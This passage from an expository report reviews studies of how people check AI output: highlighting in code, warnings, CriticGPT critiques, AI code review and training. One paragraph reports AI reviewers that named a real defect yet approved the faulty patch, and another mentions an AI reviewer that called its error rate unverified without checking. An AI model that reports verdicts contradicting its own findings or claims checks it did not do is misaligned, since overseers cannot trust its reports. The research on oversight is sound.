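*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of highlighting. Nine programmers first corrected code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, and the researchers recorded which tokens they changed. Thirty other programmers then had up to ten minutes to correct each of three pieces of the same code. Each programmer saw one piece with no highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that most of the earlier programmers had changed.

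| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. It was less certain that they were faster than with no highlights, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. In one task, the code added an unnecessary zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero, while the probability-based method highlighted ordinary words such as "if" and "return" in correct parts of the code.

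The edit-based highlights were based on corrections other people had already made to exactly the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits to new code, and would be less accurate. Even these highlights didn't mark every error. Deleting the extra zero made the code pass all the tests, but it still failed on one unusual input. A programmer who treats unmarked code as safe could miss such errors.

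Highlighting low-probability text also had mixed results in a larger experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. Another saw an argument for an answer without being told which answer it supported, and a third saw a reminder to verify the information. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

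| How people saw the advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 63% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

People shown highlighted advice resisted more of the wrong advice, but they also seem to have followed less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. They took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving the answer for people to work out added even more time, and when people estimated the number of beans in a jar with this kind of advice, they rejected much more good advice as well as bad. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of final answers.

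### Asking a second AI to criticize the first

A written critique can be more useful than a highlight because it explains what is supposedly wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize code. Much of its training used programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. In one example, CriticGPT spotted the faulty path check in a program for the folder task from Perry's experiment.

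CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors who started from its critique wrote much more complete reviews than those without it. The contractors with the critique were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they removed some of its false alarms.

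Contractors who used CriticGPT's critiques still reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues found that this was partly a trade-off, because critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. CriticGPT typically commented on about four parts of a program. If each comment takes five minutes to investigate and only one of the four is right, the person spends 20 minutes finding one bug. That may still be quicker than searching the whole program, but a person who believes a false alarm may break working code.

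A critique can also narrow people's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI's review to start from. With the AI's review, they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. They concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to, so the extra problems came from its list, and any serious defect missing from that list was still hard to find.

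*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) suggests that people should read an AI's comments as well as its verdict. It tested AI reviewers on patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the AI named a specific concern about what the code did but still passed the patch. Anthropic's small Haiku model, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the actual defect. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed these warnings.

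Most of the false alarms in that study had some basis. They were usually objections to behavior that the project's official fix shared, or demands for more than the original request required. A person can't dismiss such an objection by glancing at the code, because they have to decide whether the behavior matters. It therefore takes more effort to check than an obvious mistake, though it may occasionally lead to a worthwhile improvement.

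Results from law are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied cases in which a court can rule for one side because the other hasn't responded. An AI assessed whether each legal requirement was met, and people reviewed the same requirements with or without its recommendations. People working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. People who saw its recommendations caught most of its mistakes, and the correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. Giving a separate recommendation for each requirement probably makes checking easier, because a reviewer can compare each one with a particular part of the file.

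### Warnings and training

A general warning takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't show people where to look for errors. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the reminder was the only one of three changes that significantly improved people's choices between following and resisting advice, and it added little time. The improvement appeared only on the logic questions, with no comparable benefit on the bean-estimation task.

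Other trials have been less favorable. In one described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about equally often whether or not they received its standard warning that it can make mistakes. In another study, teaching people to doubt AI as a source made them more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Similarly, the AI reviewer called its error rate unverified but did no checking.

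Labels that identify AI-written work may have similar limits. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked programmers' eyes as they reviewed code with planted faults. Some programmers saw a label attributing parts of the code to an AI, while others saw the same parts without it. The label led programmers to spend more time, but not to examine the code more closely.

Warnings about particular weaknesses seem more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people caught more errors, across three kinds of task, after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. A doctor who knows that an AI scribe often leaves out symptoms can compare the note with the patient's complaints instead of rereading every line. Such descriptions reduce the work of checking, but someone has to update them when the model changes. Otherwise, people could end up looking for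 errors that the new model rarely makes.

There is little evidence on training. As described earlier, a 20-hour course did not stop wrong recommendations from misleading physicians in Pakistan, and consultants given an overview of prompting did worse on the brand problem than those who had only GPT-4. Learning to get better answers from an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to recognize bad ones. Training people to spot specific errors would probably work better, as it seems to with security flaws, but few experiments have compared the two kinds of training.

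### Whether the effects last at work

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Participants in the experiments by Bo, Kim and Buçinca typically finished in 10 to 15 minutes, and many probably guessed that the researchers had planted some of the errors. At work, people may see the same warning hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues expect static reminders to lose their effect as people learn to ignore them, and suggest showing them only when an error is especially likely.

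Waiting periods, general warnings and requests to answer first are most likely to lose their effect over time, because they add effort at every use without making the output easier to check. People weigh effort against reward, so they have a reason to click through a prompt, write down a careless first answer or switch to a tool without the delay. Good sources, accurate highlights, critiques, descriptions of known weaknesses and tools that filter out bad patches can keep saving time after the novelty has gone, because they reduce searching.

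Even these measures can fail if they raise too many false alarms. Suppose a highlighter marks ten passages in every report, but only one report in ten contains an error. Someone who checks every mark will investigate about 100 passages for each error found, and may reasonably start to ignore the highlights.
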